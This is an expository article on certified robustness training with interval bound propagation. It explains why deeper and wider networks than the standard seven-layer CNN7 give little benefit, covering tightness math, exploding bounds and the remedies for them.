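# Why deeper and wider networks add little to certified training with interval bounds

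## Certified training, interval bounds and the seven-layer network

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers so far, so that a program can afterwards prove that no small change to an input will alter the network's answer. The methods that currently work best use interval arithmetic to compute a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value. Nearly all of them also use the same seven-layer convolutional network, called CNN7. The rest of deep learning has moved to much larger networks over the same years, but in certified training extra depth has not helped and extra width has helped only a little.

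### Small changes, and what counts as resisting them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the network answer wrongly. Research on certified training usually limits the change in each input value to at most ε, the perturbation radius, though the attacker may change all the values at once. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so ε is often written as a fraction such as 2/255, which allows each value to go up or down by up to two steps. The usual benchmarks are MNIST (handwritten digits, with ε at 0.1 or 0.3), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, at 2/255 or 8/255) and TinyImageNet (somewhat larger photographs, at 1/255).

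A network's standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that it classifies correctly. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a program has proved that the answer stays correct under every change within ε. Certified accuracy therefore can never exceed standard accuracy.

Surviving an attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with a handwritten eight and ε = 0.1. They attacked a small network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the network's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed range. After 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, the network still classified the worst image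 they had found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify the image as a two.

### Estimating the worst case from below and from above

Ordinary training lowers the loss on unmodified images. Training for robustness should lower the worst loss that any permitted change to an image can cause, so it has a maximisation (over changes) inside a minimisation (over the network's weights). Solving the inner problem exactly is NP-hard and impractical at every training step, so training has to use estimates of the worst loss.

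Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD and trains on the inputs it finds. The loss on those inputs is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. The resulting networks perform well, but almost nothing can be proved about their robustness. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained CNN7 this way on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and got a standard accuracy of 88.2%. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, failed to fool the network on 73.3% of test images, but a verifier given up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. Many of the others may well be robust too, but the verifier could not prove it.

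Certified training in its original form instead computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If that bound is low enough, the network is guaranteed to be robust. But the bound can be far above the true worst-case loss, and training then focuses on lowering the bound whether or not the network was fragile. De Palma's best certified network on the same benchmark, again a CNN7, reached 64.4% certified accuracy on those 500 images, but its standard accuracy was 81.6%, almost seven points below that of the adversarially trained network.

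### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the bounds used here by passing a box, meaning one interval for each input value, through the network layer by layer. The box has a centre c and a radius r, where each entry of r is half the length of the corresponding interval. At the input, c is the image and every entry of r is ε.

A linear layer with weights W and biases b (a convolution is a special case) turns the centre c into Wc + b and the radius r into |W|r, where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. Each input can sit at whichever end of its interval pushes the output furthest, so every weight adds to the radius, whatever its sign. A ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values with zero, clips both ends of the interval at zero. Passing the centre and radius through the network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

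A small made-up network shows the rules at work. Take two inputs with centre (0.55, 0.45) and ε = 0.1, so the first lies in [0.45, 0.65] and the second in [0.35, 0.55]. The first layer has two neurons, one computing the sum of the inputs and the other the first minus the second:

- The centre becomes (1.0, 0.1) and the radius (0.2, 0.2), which gives the intervals [0.8, 1.2] and [−0.1, 0.3].
- The ReLU leaves the first interval alone and clips the second to [0, 0.3]. The second neuron is an unstable ReLU, one that can be either on or off within the allowed changes.
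- Call the two values h₁ and h₂. The last layer computes a score for each of two classes, y₁ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.3 and y₂ = h₁ − h₂. IBP puts y₁ in [1.1, 1.8] and y₂ in [0.5, 1.2].

If class 1 is correct, the worst case these intervals allow has y₂ at its upper bound and y₁ at its lower bound. Class 2 then scores 0.1 higher, so IBP cannot certify the input. But the network is robust there, because h₁ cancels in the difference between the scores. That difference, y₂ − y₁, is −2h₂ − 0.3, and h₂ is never negative, so class 1 always scores at least 0.3 higher.

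IBP fails to show this because it bounds h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. For y₁ to reach 1.8, h₁ must be 1.2 while h₂ is 0.3, but h₁ = 1.2 requires the second input to be at its highest and h₂ = 0.3 requires it to be at its lowest. The scores' true ranges are [1.2, 1.6] and [0.7, 1.1], which would have been enough for a proof. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a two-layer example with a bigger gap between the IBP bound and the true scores, in which the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one but the IBP bound has it winning by 0.6.

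Turning the bound into a training loss takes one more step. For each wrong class i, let uᵢ be the upper bound on its score minus the score of the correct class. The IBP loss is the ordinary cross-entropy with these worst-case differences put in place of the real ones:

loss = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(uᵢ))

In the example, the loss on the unchanged input is 0.47, the true worst-case loss is 0.55, and the IBP loss is 0.74. An adversarial loss would be between 0.47 and 0.55, depending on how good the attack was.

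Others had already trained with intervals, but Gowal and colleagues got the method to work well with a few changes that have lasted. Since the loss depends only on differences between scores, they merged the subtraction into the last weight matrix and bounded the result directly, instead of bounding the final layer separately. In the example this removes the whole error, because h₁ cancels before any interval arithmetic is done, but it only helps at the last layer. They also started training at ε = 0 and raised it slowly to the target, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss until the two counted equally. These changes raised the best certified accuracy for a single network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 21.8% to 32.0%, ahead of methods with much more precise bounds.

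### Later losses, and the verifier that runs after training

Networks trained on the pure IBP loss are easy to certify but not very accurate. The leading later methods mix some adversarial training back in.

SABR first runs an attack, then propagates a small box around the attacked point. The box's radius is a fixed fraction of ε, and the box is shifted where necessary to keep it inside the permitted range. SABR is plain IBP when the fraction is 1 and close to adversarial training when it is near 0. MTL-IBP's loss is a weighted average, (1 − α) times the adversarial loss plus α times the IBP loss. IBP-R is adversarial training that uses IBP only as a regulariser. For each ReLU, the regulariser multiplies how far the interval reaches above zero by how far it reaches below, so it penalises only unstable ReLUs.

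None of these three losses is still a true upper bound on the worst case, so a low loss does not prove that a network is robust. The proof has to come later from a complete verifier, a program that can settle any robustness question about a network, given enough time. Most current verifiers of this kind use branch and bound. They first try a bound that is fairly quick to compute. If it fails, they pick an unstable ReLU, split the problem into two cases, with that ReLU on or off, and try again on each. The example above needs one split, and both halves then give the exact answer. A network with k unstable ReLUs may need up to 2ᵏ cases, which is why the worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the network.

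In practice everyone sets a time limit and counts an image as uncertified when time runs out. A published certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the network's robust accuracy, and it depends on the verifier as well as on the network. Gowal and colleagues already used a complete verifier with a ten-minute limit. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used IBP bounds alone at test time, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of papers that ran a complete verifier. De Palma reports that verification took from under eight hours on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to about twelve days on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

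*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives a recent comparison. The paper's own method, AD-CERT, keeps the IBP term of MTL-IBP and replaces the adversarial term with one that pulls the network's outputs on attacked images towards an adversarially trained "teacher" network's outputs on the clean images. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

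| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

The newer losses have made a large difference at small radii. At 8/255, they have added about five points of standard accuracy over well-tuned IBP and almost no certified accuracy. Single rows like these need some caution, because every method has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned the methods automatically across the whole trade-off. They found less recent progress than the original papers suggest, especially at larger radii. SABR was generally ahead where standard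 accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP was ahead on certified accuracy. A half-point gain from a change of architecture is therefore hard to distinguish from the effect of better tuning.

### CNN7

CNN7 has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Its layout for CIFAR-10, where images are 32 by 32 pixels, is as follows.

| Layer | Type | Channels or neurons | Stride | Output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
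| 1 | 3×3 convolution | 64 | 1 | 32×32 |
| 2 | 3×3 convolution | 64 | 1 | 32×32 |
| 3 | 3×3 convolution | 128 | 2 | 16×16 |
| 4 | 3×3 convolution | 128 | 1 | 16×16 |
| 5 | 3×3 convolution | 128 | 1 | 16×16 |
| 6 | fully connected | 512 | – | – |
| 7 | fully connected | 10 (one per class) | – | – |

The modern version applies batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a stable mean and variance, and then a ReLU after every layer but the last. The network has about 230,000 hidden neurons and 17 million parameters. Layer 6 has 16.8 million weights because it connects 32,768 inputs to 512 neurons, while the five convolutions share roughly 400,000. For TinyImageNet, whose images are twice as wide and high, Melis and colleagues double the stride of the fifth layer to save computation, which also keeps layer 6 at its usual size.

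The seven-layer network began as the largest of three that Gowal and colleagues trained, which they called small, medium and large. At the time it had far more hidden neurons than any other network in the verification literature. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the CROWN-IBP method, reused all three as DM-Small, DM-Medium and DM-Large, and used DM-Large for its main results. By 2020 researchers were using a version with batch normalisation after the convolutions but not after layer 6.

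Shi and colleagues added batch normalisation after layer 6 as well as on the convolutions. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the average certified accuracy of plain IBP training to 33.0%, compared with 30.8% with batch normalisation on the convolutions only and 30.6% with none. They also tried two larger designs with shortcut connections, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, but CNN7 gave the best results overall.

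The seven-layer network, CNN7, is still the default. Melis and colleagues call it "standard" and "widely adopted", and use it throughout their comparison. All of De Palma's main experiments also use it, "in line with previous work". Both papers use it for the teacher network too, although the teacher needs no certificate and could have been larger. De Palma found that giving the teacher the same architecture as the student helped in practice.

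Neither a lack of experiments with larger networks nor the slowness of verifiers fully explains the reliance on CNN7. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP and found that certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening CNN7 kept raising this accuracy, but by less and less. They measured it with IBP bounds, so verifier timeouts did not affect the results. When larger networks do worse, the usual explanation is overfitting, in which a network fits the training images better but the improvement fails to carry over to new ones. Here the fit itself got worse beyond seven layers and improved only slightly with more channels, although a larger network can normally fit its training data at least as well as a smaller one.

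## How interval bounds lose precision with width and depth before training

Interval bounds on a network with random weights loosen slowly with width and very fast with depth, so a larger network starts certified training from a worse position. Mao and colleagues derived the rates for networks simple enough that both the IBP box and the best possible box have formulas, then measured the same quantity on CNN7. They also wrote all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

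### Paths that cancel

A deep linear network is a stack of weight matrices W₁, W₂, …, W_L with no activation functions between them. It would make a poor image classifier because it computes the same function as the single matrix W_L ⋯ W₂W₁, but IBP still loses precision between its layers.

At each layer, IBP multiplies the box's radius by |W|, the weight matrix without its minus signs. The layer-wise box, meaning the output box that IBP computes, therefore has

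layer-wise radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

where ε now stands for a vector with the perturbation radius in every entry. The optimal box is the smallest box that contains every output the network can really produce. For a single matrix, IBP already gives the optimal box, because each input enters each output only once. The method in *InTAct* (2025), which limits how far a network drifts when it learns new tasks, has exact bounds for this reason: it bounds one layer at a time. A whole linear network is equivalent to one matrix, so

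optimal radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

The two boxes have the same centre but different radii. IBP computes the radius by taking the absolute values of each matrix's entries before multiplying the matrices, whereas the optimal radius is computed by multiplying the matrices first and then taking absolute values.

With two layers, an input affects an output through every hidden neuron. Each route through a hidden neuron is a path, and its effect is the product of the weights into and out of that neuron. The network adds these effects with their signs, so paths worth +3 and −2 have a net effect of 1. IBP adds their absolute values and gets 5. Its total is never smaller than the size of the net effect, and the two are equal only if no two paths between that input and output have opposite signs.

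A small example is the matrix H, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), applied to two inputs that can each vary by ε in either direction.

- The first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each has radius 2ε, and IBP is exact so far.
- The second layer applies H again. Its first output is h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, because x₂ cancels, so the true radius is 2ε. IBP adds the radii of h₁ and h₂ and gets 4ε.
- After four layers of H the outputs are 4x₁ and 4x₂, with a true radius of 4ε. The IBP radius has doubled at every layer and is 16ε.

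IBP's box is twice too large after two layers and four times too large after four. After seven it is eight times too large.

### The same loss in older interval arithmetic

Numerical analysts knew about this problem, called the dependency problem, long before anyone trained neural networks with intervals. Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, explained that interval arithmetic treats every occurrence of a variable as a separate variable, so errors that would cancel in a subtraction no longer do. The standard example is x − x with x between 0 and 1, which always equals 0, although interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. The same thing happens in the example with H, where x₂ occurs in both h₁ and h₂ and the second layer needs x₂ − x₂.

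Moore also described the loss geometrically, as the wrapping effect. Suppose a program tracks a region of possible values through many steps and, at each step, encloses it in a new box with sides parallel to the axes. The boxes can grow without limit, even if the region is a rectangle that only rotates. Rump and Kashiwagi describe the simplest case in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, where a square turned by 45 degrees needs a box whose radii are √2 times as large. H also turns a square by 45 degrees, but reflects and stretches it too. The square becomes a diamond, IBP puts a box around the diamond, and the next layer transforms the whole box, including corners that no input can reach.

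For a chain of linear layers, the dependency problem and the wrapping effect describe the same loss of precision. Moore encountered this connection when he tried to reduce wrapping in a differential-equation solver by letting the coordinates move with the solution. At first the bounds grew even faster, because the new formulas contained subtractions in which terms cancel, and interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation. He had to carry out those subtractions symbolically beforehand.

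*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) studies repeated multiplication by the same matrix, the closest classical match to a deep network. In one example, a signal filter, each new value is 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before it, plus a nearly constant input. The real values settle at about 14, but the computed interval has length 0.1 after one step, 117 after ten and about 10³³ after a hundred. The intervals grow because the recurrence for their lengths has plus 0.9 in place of minus 0.9. The long-run growth factor per step (the spectral radius) is about 0.95 for the filter's matrix A but about 2.2 for |A|, the matrix of its entries' absolute values, so the values converge while their intervals keep growing.

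One remedy Revol tested is to multiply several copies of A together first and apply interval arithmetic only to the product. Terms of opposite sign can then cancel before interval arithmetic takes absolute values. In a neural network, the ReLUs between the matrices prevent this, because the product depends on which ReLUs are on. No ReLU follows the final weight matrix, so Gowal and colleagues could merge the subtraction of the scores into it.

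### Tightness

Mao and colleagues measure the loss of precision by the tightness τ. For each output, τ is the radius of the optimal box divided by the radius of the layer-wise box. If τ is 1 for every input box, the network is propagation invariant and IBP is exact. If τ is near 0, the IBP bounds are useless. For layers of H, τ is 1/2 at two layers, 1/4 at four and 1/8 at seven.

A network is robust on an input exactly when every wrong class stays below the right one throughout the optimal box for the score differences. In a linear network, the radii of the optimal box and the IBP box both grow in proportion to ε, so for any one score difference, IBP can certify only τ (the tightness) times the perturbation radius that the network withstands. If the network withstands changes of up to 0.08 and τ is 1/4, IBP can certify only changes of up to 0.02.

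Multiplying a weight matrix by a constant scales both radii by the same factor, so τ does not change. Initialisation schemes that control the size of the bounds by rescaling the weights therefore cannot make the bounds tighter.

### Width

Unlike H, an untrained network has random weights. In a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons, each input reaches each output by d paths. If the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1, two calculations give the average tightness.

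- **IBP's total.** The absolute value of a standard Gaussian number averages √(2/π). A path is the product of two independent ones, so its absolute value averages 2/π, and d paths add up to 2d/π.
- **The true total.** This is the absolute value of X₁Y₁ + … + X_dY_d, where the Xs and Ys are the weights of the two layers. If the Ys are held fixed, the sum is itself Gaussian, with variance Y₁² + … + Y_d². Its absolute value then averages √(2/π) times the square root of that variance. The square root, which is the length of a random Gaussian vector, averages √2 Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

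Dividing the second average by the first gives

τ(d) = √π Γ((d+1)/2) / (d Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d))

A different variance would multiply both totals by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, and the number of inputs cancels too. The result is a ratio of average radii, which can differ somewhat from the average ratio over many random networks.

With one hidden neuron, τ is 1 because there are no terms to cancel. It falls to 0.79 with two neurons, 0.16 with 64 and 0.056 with 500, which is close to the 512 neurons in CNN7's sixth layer. The decline is slow because a sum of d terms with random signs typically grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. The ratio shrinks like 1/√d, so halving the tightness of a two-layer network takes about four times as many hidden neurons.

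In convolutional networks, the number of paths depends on the filter size as well as the number of channels. With two 3×3 convolutions and 64 channels between them, an input can reach an output through one to nine positions in each channel, so there are 64 to 576 paths. The same calculation gives a tightness of about 0.08 for this pair, roughly half the value for 64 fully connected neurons.

### Depth

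To extend the result to L layers, Mao and colleagues group the layers into pairs. Within each pair, the average optimal radius is τ(d) times the average layer-wise radius, where d is the width of the hidden layer inside the pair. Multiplying the pairs together while ignoring any cancellation between them can only overestimate the optimal box. The pairs are independent, so their averages multiply, and so do the factors τ(d). If L is odd, one layer is left over and enlarges both boxes equally. Tightness falls as width rises, so the narrowest hidden layer, with width d_min, gives a bound for the whole network:

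τ ≤ τ(d_min)^⌊L/2⌋

where ⌊L/2⌋ is the number of complete pairs. Seven layers contain three. At width 64, τ is then at most 0.0038, which means that the IBP box is on average at least 260 times too large. At width 500 it is at least 5,700 times too large.

The true values are much worse, because the pairing argument leaves out the cancellation between pairs. For Gaussian weights, a small extension of the width calculation gives the exact ratio. Follow the effect of a single input through the network. Each random layer multiplies the length of the vector of hidden values by an independent random factor, whose average is the average length of a Gaussian vector used above. Every hidden layer then contributes its own factor, so that

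τ = τ(d₁) × τ(d₂) × ⋯ × τ(d_{L−1})

A seven-layer network has six hidden layers and therefore six factors. The table compares the bound with the exact value when all hidden layers have the same width.

| Hidden width | τ, two layers | τ, seven layers (upper bound) | τ, seven layers (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.029 | 0.00086 |
| 64 | 0.16 | 0.0038 | 0.000014 |
| 500 | 0.056 | 0.00018 | 0.000000031 |
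| 1,024 | 0.039 | 0.000060 | 0.0000000036 |

At width 64, the IBP box of a random seven-layer linear network is about 70,000 times too large.

Tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, because width is in the base of the formula and depth is in the exponent. Extra neurons in a layer add parallel paths, which make IBP's total grow in proportion to the width. The true total also grows, like the square root of the width, and this offsets part of the loss in tightness. An extra layer takes a box that is already too large and enlarges it by a further factor, and no later layer can undo the earlier excess.

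Adding one more layer of 64 neurons to the seven-layer network divides its tightness by 6.4. Doubling the width of all six hidden layers divides it by 8. Doubling the depth to fourteen layers reduces the tightness from about 10⁻⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Doubling the width therefore reduces tightness much less than doubling the depth, but the effect of widening grows with depth. In a two-layer network, doubling the width divides the tightness by only 1.4.

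### Networks with ReLUs

A ReLU network has no single equivalent matrix, and computing its optimal box is intractable in general. Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by considering very small input boxes. Unless some neuron's value is exactly zero before its ReLU, a small enough change to the input will not switch any ReLU on or off. Neurons that are off output zero and neurons that are on pass their values through unchanged, so the network is linear within that range.

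Local tightness is the tightness of this linear network. Formally, it is the rate at which the optimal box grows as ε rises from zero, divided by the rate at which the layer-wise box grows. It can be computed by zeroing the rows of each weight matrix that belong to switched-off neurons, then applying the two radius formulas. It depends on the input because different images switch on different neurons.

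With random weights, about half of the hidden neurons output zero for any given image. A two-layer ReLU network with d hidden neurons therefore has about d/2 working paths between each input and output. Its tightness is close to that of a linear network half as wide, or about √2 times that of a linear network of the same width. Mao and colleagues proved that this factor approaches √2 as the width grows. Their simulations on MNIST gave 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the theoretical 1.414.

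The theorem covers two layers, but the same argument applies to each hidden layer in turn. For the seven-layer network with width 64, the six hidden layers together raise the tightness by a factor of about 8, from 0.000014 to about 0.00011. The IBP box is still about 9,000 times too large, because switching off half the neurons removes many paths but doesn't give the remaining paths the same sign.

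Local tightness is exact only for very small boxes, so its error was measured at realistic sizes. Mixed-integer linear programming can find the true range of each output by representing each ReLU's state as a yes-or-no variable. It is slow, and the networks in this check had only three layers. Two networks were trained on MNIST at ε = 0.05, one with PGD and one with IBP. Local tightness was within 0.5% of the true tightness for boxes up to that size, and the error rose to 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

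On CIFAR-10, the error stayed below 0.3% for the PGD-trained network, while local tightness was consistently about 1.2% too high for the IBP-trained one. The largest radius the paper discusses for CIFAR-10 is 0.01. The paper describes this as larger than 8/255, but 8/255 is about 0.031, so the check covers the benchmark at 2/255 and not the one at 8/255. In any case, errors of a percent or two are tiny next to differences of several orders of magnitude.

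Mao and colleagues then measured local tightness on randomly initialised versions of CNN7 for CIFAR-10, with and without the ReLUs. In both versions, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts. In the plots on their conference poster, the width runs from 16 to 1,024 and the tightness scale has marks from 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹². The exact formula for a plain seven-layer network predicts a fall by a factor of roughly 260,000 over those widths, which is consistent with that scale. The depth plot runs from 3 to 13 layers, with marks from 10⁻² down to 10⁻¹⁸. Tightness therefore falls by something like a factor of ten or more with each added layer, and no plausible change in width would reduce it as much as going from 3 to 13 layers does.

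### Larger boxes, skip connections and trained weights

These results are for plain chains of layers with random weights and, if the network has ReLUs, very small input boxes. Each of these conditions affects how well the results apply to certified training.

With larger boxes, some ReLUs are unstable, and no single linear network describes the whole box. Mao and colleagues point out that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the radii that researchers usually study, but those networks are trained. In an untrained network, IBP's intervals for the deeper neurons can be so wide that they cross zero even where no permitted input change could switch the neuron, and IBP must then treat it as unstable. Nobody has compared local with exact tightness for an untrained CNN7, so the curves at initialisation are a better guide to how fast precision falls than to the size of the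 error at 2/255 or 8/255.

A skip connection changes the formula by adding a layer's input to its output, so a simple linear block computes x + Wx. Its optimal radius is |I + W|ε, where I is the identity matrix. IBP bounds x and Wx separately before adding them, which gives (I + |W|)ε. Within one block, it therefore loses precision only where a negative diagonal entry in W offsets the 1 in I, and this loss is small if the weights in W are small. A deep network of such blocks could therefore be much tighter before training than a plain chain with the same number of layers, and the exponential bound above does not apply to it.

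The assumption that weights are random matters most of the three. At initialisation, the signs of the paths are effectively random, so the paths largely cancel. Training with IBP can change the weights so that far fewer paths oppose each other, which raises tightness by many orders of magnitude. The lower the tightness at initialisation, the more training has to raise it, and adding a few layers lowers it far more than adding a few channels.

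## Why stopping bounds from exploding does not make them precise

A second problem with network size is that IBP's intervals grow in absolute length from layer to layer. In a large untrained network, they can become so long that training diverges or gets stuck on a useless solution. Researchers have largely fixed this by controlling the size of the bounds, but this does not make the bounds tighter.

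### How fast the intervals grow

Shi and colleagues worked out the average growth per layer for random weights. A neuron with n inputs adds up n intervals, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. If E|W| is the average absolute weight, the layer multiplies the average interval length by n E|W|. The ReLU in front of it halves the length on average, because an interval centred at c is as likely as one centred at −c, and the parts of the two that lie above zero add up to one full length. Together,

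growth factor = (n/2) E|W|

The factor depends on how the starting weights are drawn. Xavier initialisation, a common default, gives √n/4 in the version used here. Kaiming initialisation, which keeps the spread of ordinary activations constant in ReLU networks, gives √(n/π) with Gaussian weights. The table shows both factors for the layers of CNN7 without batch normalisation.

| Initialisation | Layer 1 (n = 27) | Layers 2 and 3 (n = 576) | Layers 4 and 5 (n = 1,152) | Layer 6 (n = 32,768) |
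|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Kaiming, Gaussian | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |

With Xavier weights, the intervals grow by a factor of about 117,000 between the output of layer 1 and the output of layer 6. Doubling the number of channels throughout would multiply that factor by 5.7, or √2 for each of the five layers. Inserting one more convolution with 128 channels would multiply it by 8.5. The bounds therefore grow polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, and tightness worsens in the same way.

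Early methods dealt with exploding bounds by raising ε slowly from zero, which gives the network time to learn to shrink the bounds before they can disrupt training. One version of CROWN-IBP used 900 of its 2,000 epochs (passes through the training images) for this warm-up. Shi and colleagues regard the long warm-up as a slow way to find better starting weights. Starting weights do affect the result. When they trained CNN7 with plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 31.9% with Kaiming initialisation and 33.0% with Xavier.

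### Why IBP training switches neurons off

For a given image and ε, a ReLU neuron is dead if its upper bound is zero or less, active if its lower bound is zero or more, and unstable otherwise. A dead neuron outputs zero for every permitted change, so its interval has no length and adds nothing to the intervals of the next layer. An active neuron passes on its whole interval, and an unstable one passes on only the part above zero. Training can therefore lower the IBP loss by switching neurons off, even if they helped tell the classes apart.

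In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that most neurons in DM-Large, the older version of the seven-layer network, were dead after IBP training on CIFAR-10. In a normally trained network, more than 95% were unstable. The researchers point out that no gradient passes back through a dead neuron, so training can stall, and that a layer whose outputs are mostly zero can represent less. Shi and colleagues saw the same bias toward dead neurons and found that a shorter warm-up made it worse.

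Extra neurons in a larger network only help if training keeps them active. If three quarters of the neurons in a 128-channel layer are inactive for some image, the layer has about as many active neurons as a fully active 32-channel layer. Widening the layer adds neurons that training can use, but it can also easily switch them off. Extra depth gives gradients more layers to pass through, and in a plain chain of layers they need an active neuron in each one.

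The definition of "dead" applies to one image at a time, so a neuron that is dead for a picture of a ship may be active for a picture of a frog. A high share of dead neurons therefore means that few neurons respond to any one image, but it doesn't show how many never respond to any image.

### Three remedies

The first remedy is a new initialisation. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, E|W| is √(2/π) σ. Setting the growth factor to 1 and solving for σ gives

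σ = √(2π)/n

so the average interval keeps the same length from layer to layer, however wide or deep the network is. The weights this requires are very small. In layer 6 of CNN7 they are about 40 times smaller than Xavier's. The ordinary signal, meaning the variation in a neuron's value from one image to another, then shrinks at every layer.

The second remedy is batch normalisation after every layer, as in the modern CNN7. It takes the mean and spread of each neuron's values on the unmodified images, and applies the same shift and scaling to the bounds. The shift centres the values near zero, so fewer neurons end up entirely below it. Shi and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CNN7 at 8/255:

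| Batch normalisation | Dead neurons | Active neurons | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 7.4% | 30.1% |
| Shift only | 84.7% | 13.5% | 31.9% |
| Scaling only | 80.4% | 16.9% | 32.2% |
| Both | 75.9% | 21.3% | 34.4% |

Even with both parts, three quarters of the neurons were dead. Batch normalisation is also easy to get wrong in certified training. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that reimplements the main methods, reports that some published code used a different mean and spread for the ordinary loss than for the robust loss, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks.

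The third remedy is a pair of regularisers, extra terms in the loss that shrink to zero as ε reaches its target. One penalises a layer if its average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's. The other compares the active and dead neurons in each layer by how much each group contributes to the mean and variance of the interval centres. It penalises the layer if one group contributes more than twice as much as the other.

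The next table shows the results of adding these pieces to plain IBP training of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five runs. Each cell lists standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Components | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch normalisation | 41.3 / 30.1 | 46.2 / 33.0 |
| … and new initialisation | 41.1 / 30.4 | 45.4 / 32.4 |
| … and both regularisers, old initialisation | 41.2 / 30.7 | 47.6 / 33.7 |
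| … and new initialisation, bound-size regulariser | 43.2 / 31.0 | 46.9 / 33.3 |
| … and new initialisation, balancing regulariser | 41.5 / 30.6 | 46.7 / 33.5 |
| All components | 43.4 / 31.2 | 48.3 / 34.4 |

Although the new initialisation is what directly stops the explosion, it does little by itself and seems to have hurt results slightly in the longer runs. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking signal. Early in the warm-up, ε is close to zero, so training is nearly ordinary, and a network whose outputs hardly vary is a poor starting point for ordinary training. With the regularisers, the initialisation adds about half a percentage point or a little more of certified accuracy. Shi and colleagues found it more useful in a residual network, where the bounds exploded more severely.

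Batch normalisation also undoes part of the initialisation's effect. It divides by the spread of the ordinary signal, which makes the intervals long again when that spread is tiny. Shi and colleagues recorded the ratio of the last layer's interval length to the input's in CNN7 with full batch normalisation. If the logarithms they report are natural, the ratio in the first epoch was about 12 million with the old initialisation and 100,000 with the new one. By the fourth epoch, the two ratios differed only by a factor of about two.

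Together, though, the remedies worked well. Shi and colleagues trained for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on TinyImageNet, while earlier work had used 2,000 to 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 800 on TinyImageNet. Their best CIFAR-10 run reached 35.0% certified accuracy, compared with 33.4% for a CROWN-IBP network trained for 2,000 epochs. It took under three hours on one graphics processor, while the CROWN-IBP run took about 58 processor-hours. The remedies soon became standard. CTBENCH uses them for every IBP-based method it covers, and Kaulen and colleagues note that all the leading methods still include the regularisers.

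### An activation function with two flat ends

To reduce the number of dead neurons, Lyu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a parameterised ramp function, ParamRamp. It is flat or nearly flat below zero, rises like a ReLU above zero, and levels off again at a point r that training adjusts for each neuron. A ReLU neuron can block a perturbation only by outputting zero. A ParamRamp neuron can also block it by staying on the upper flat part, where its output is constant but not zero, so it can still pass information about the image to the next layer.

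With plain IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised the certified accuracy of DM-Large from 44.8% to 52.2%. A leaky ReLU, which keeps a slight slope below zero so that gradients can pass, reached 48.0%. At 8/255 the ramp raised it from 29.2% to 32.7%. The gains were smaller with CROWN-IBP training: 33.1% to 34.8% at 8/255, and only 54.0% to 54.3% at 2/255. (All these figures use IBP bounds at test time.)

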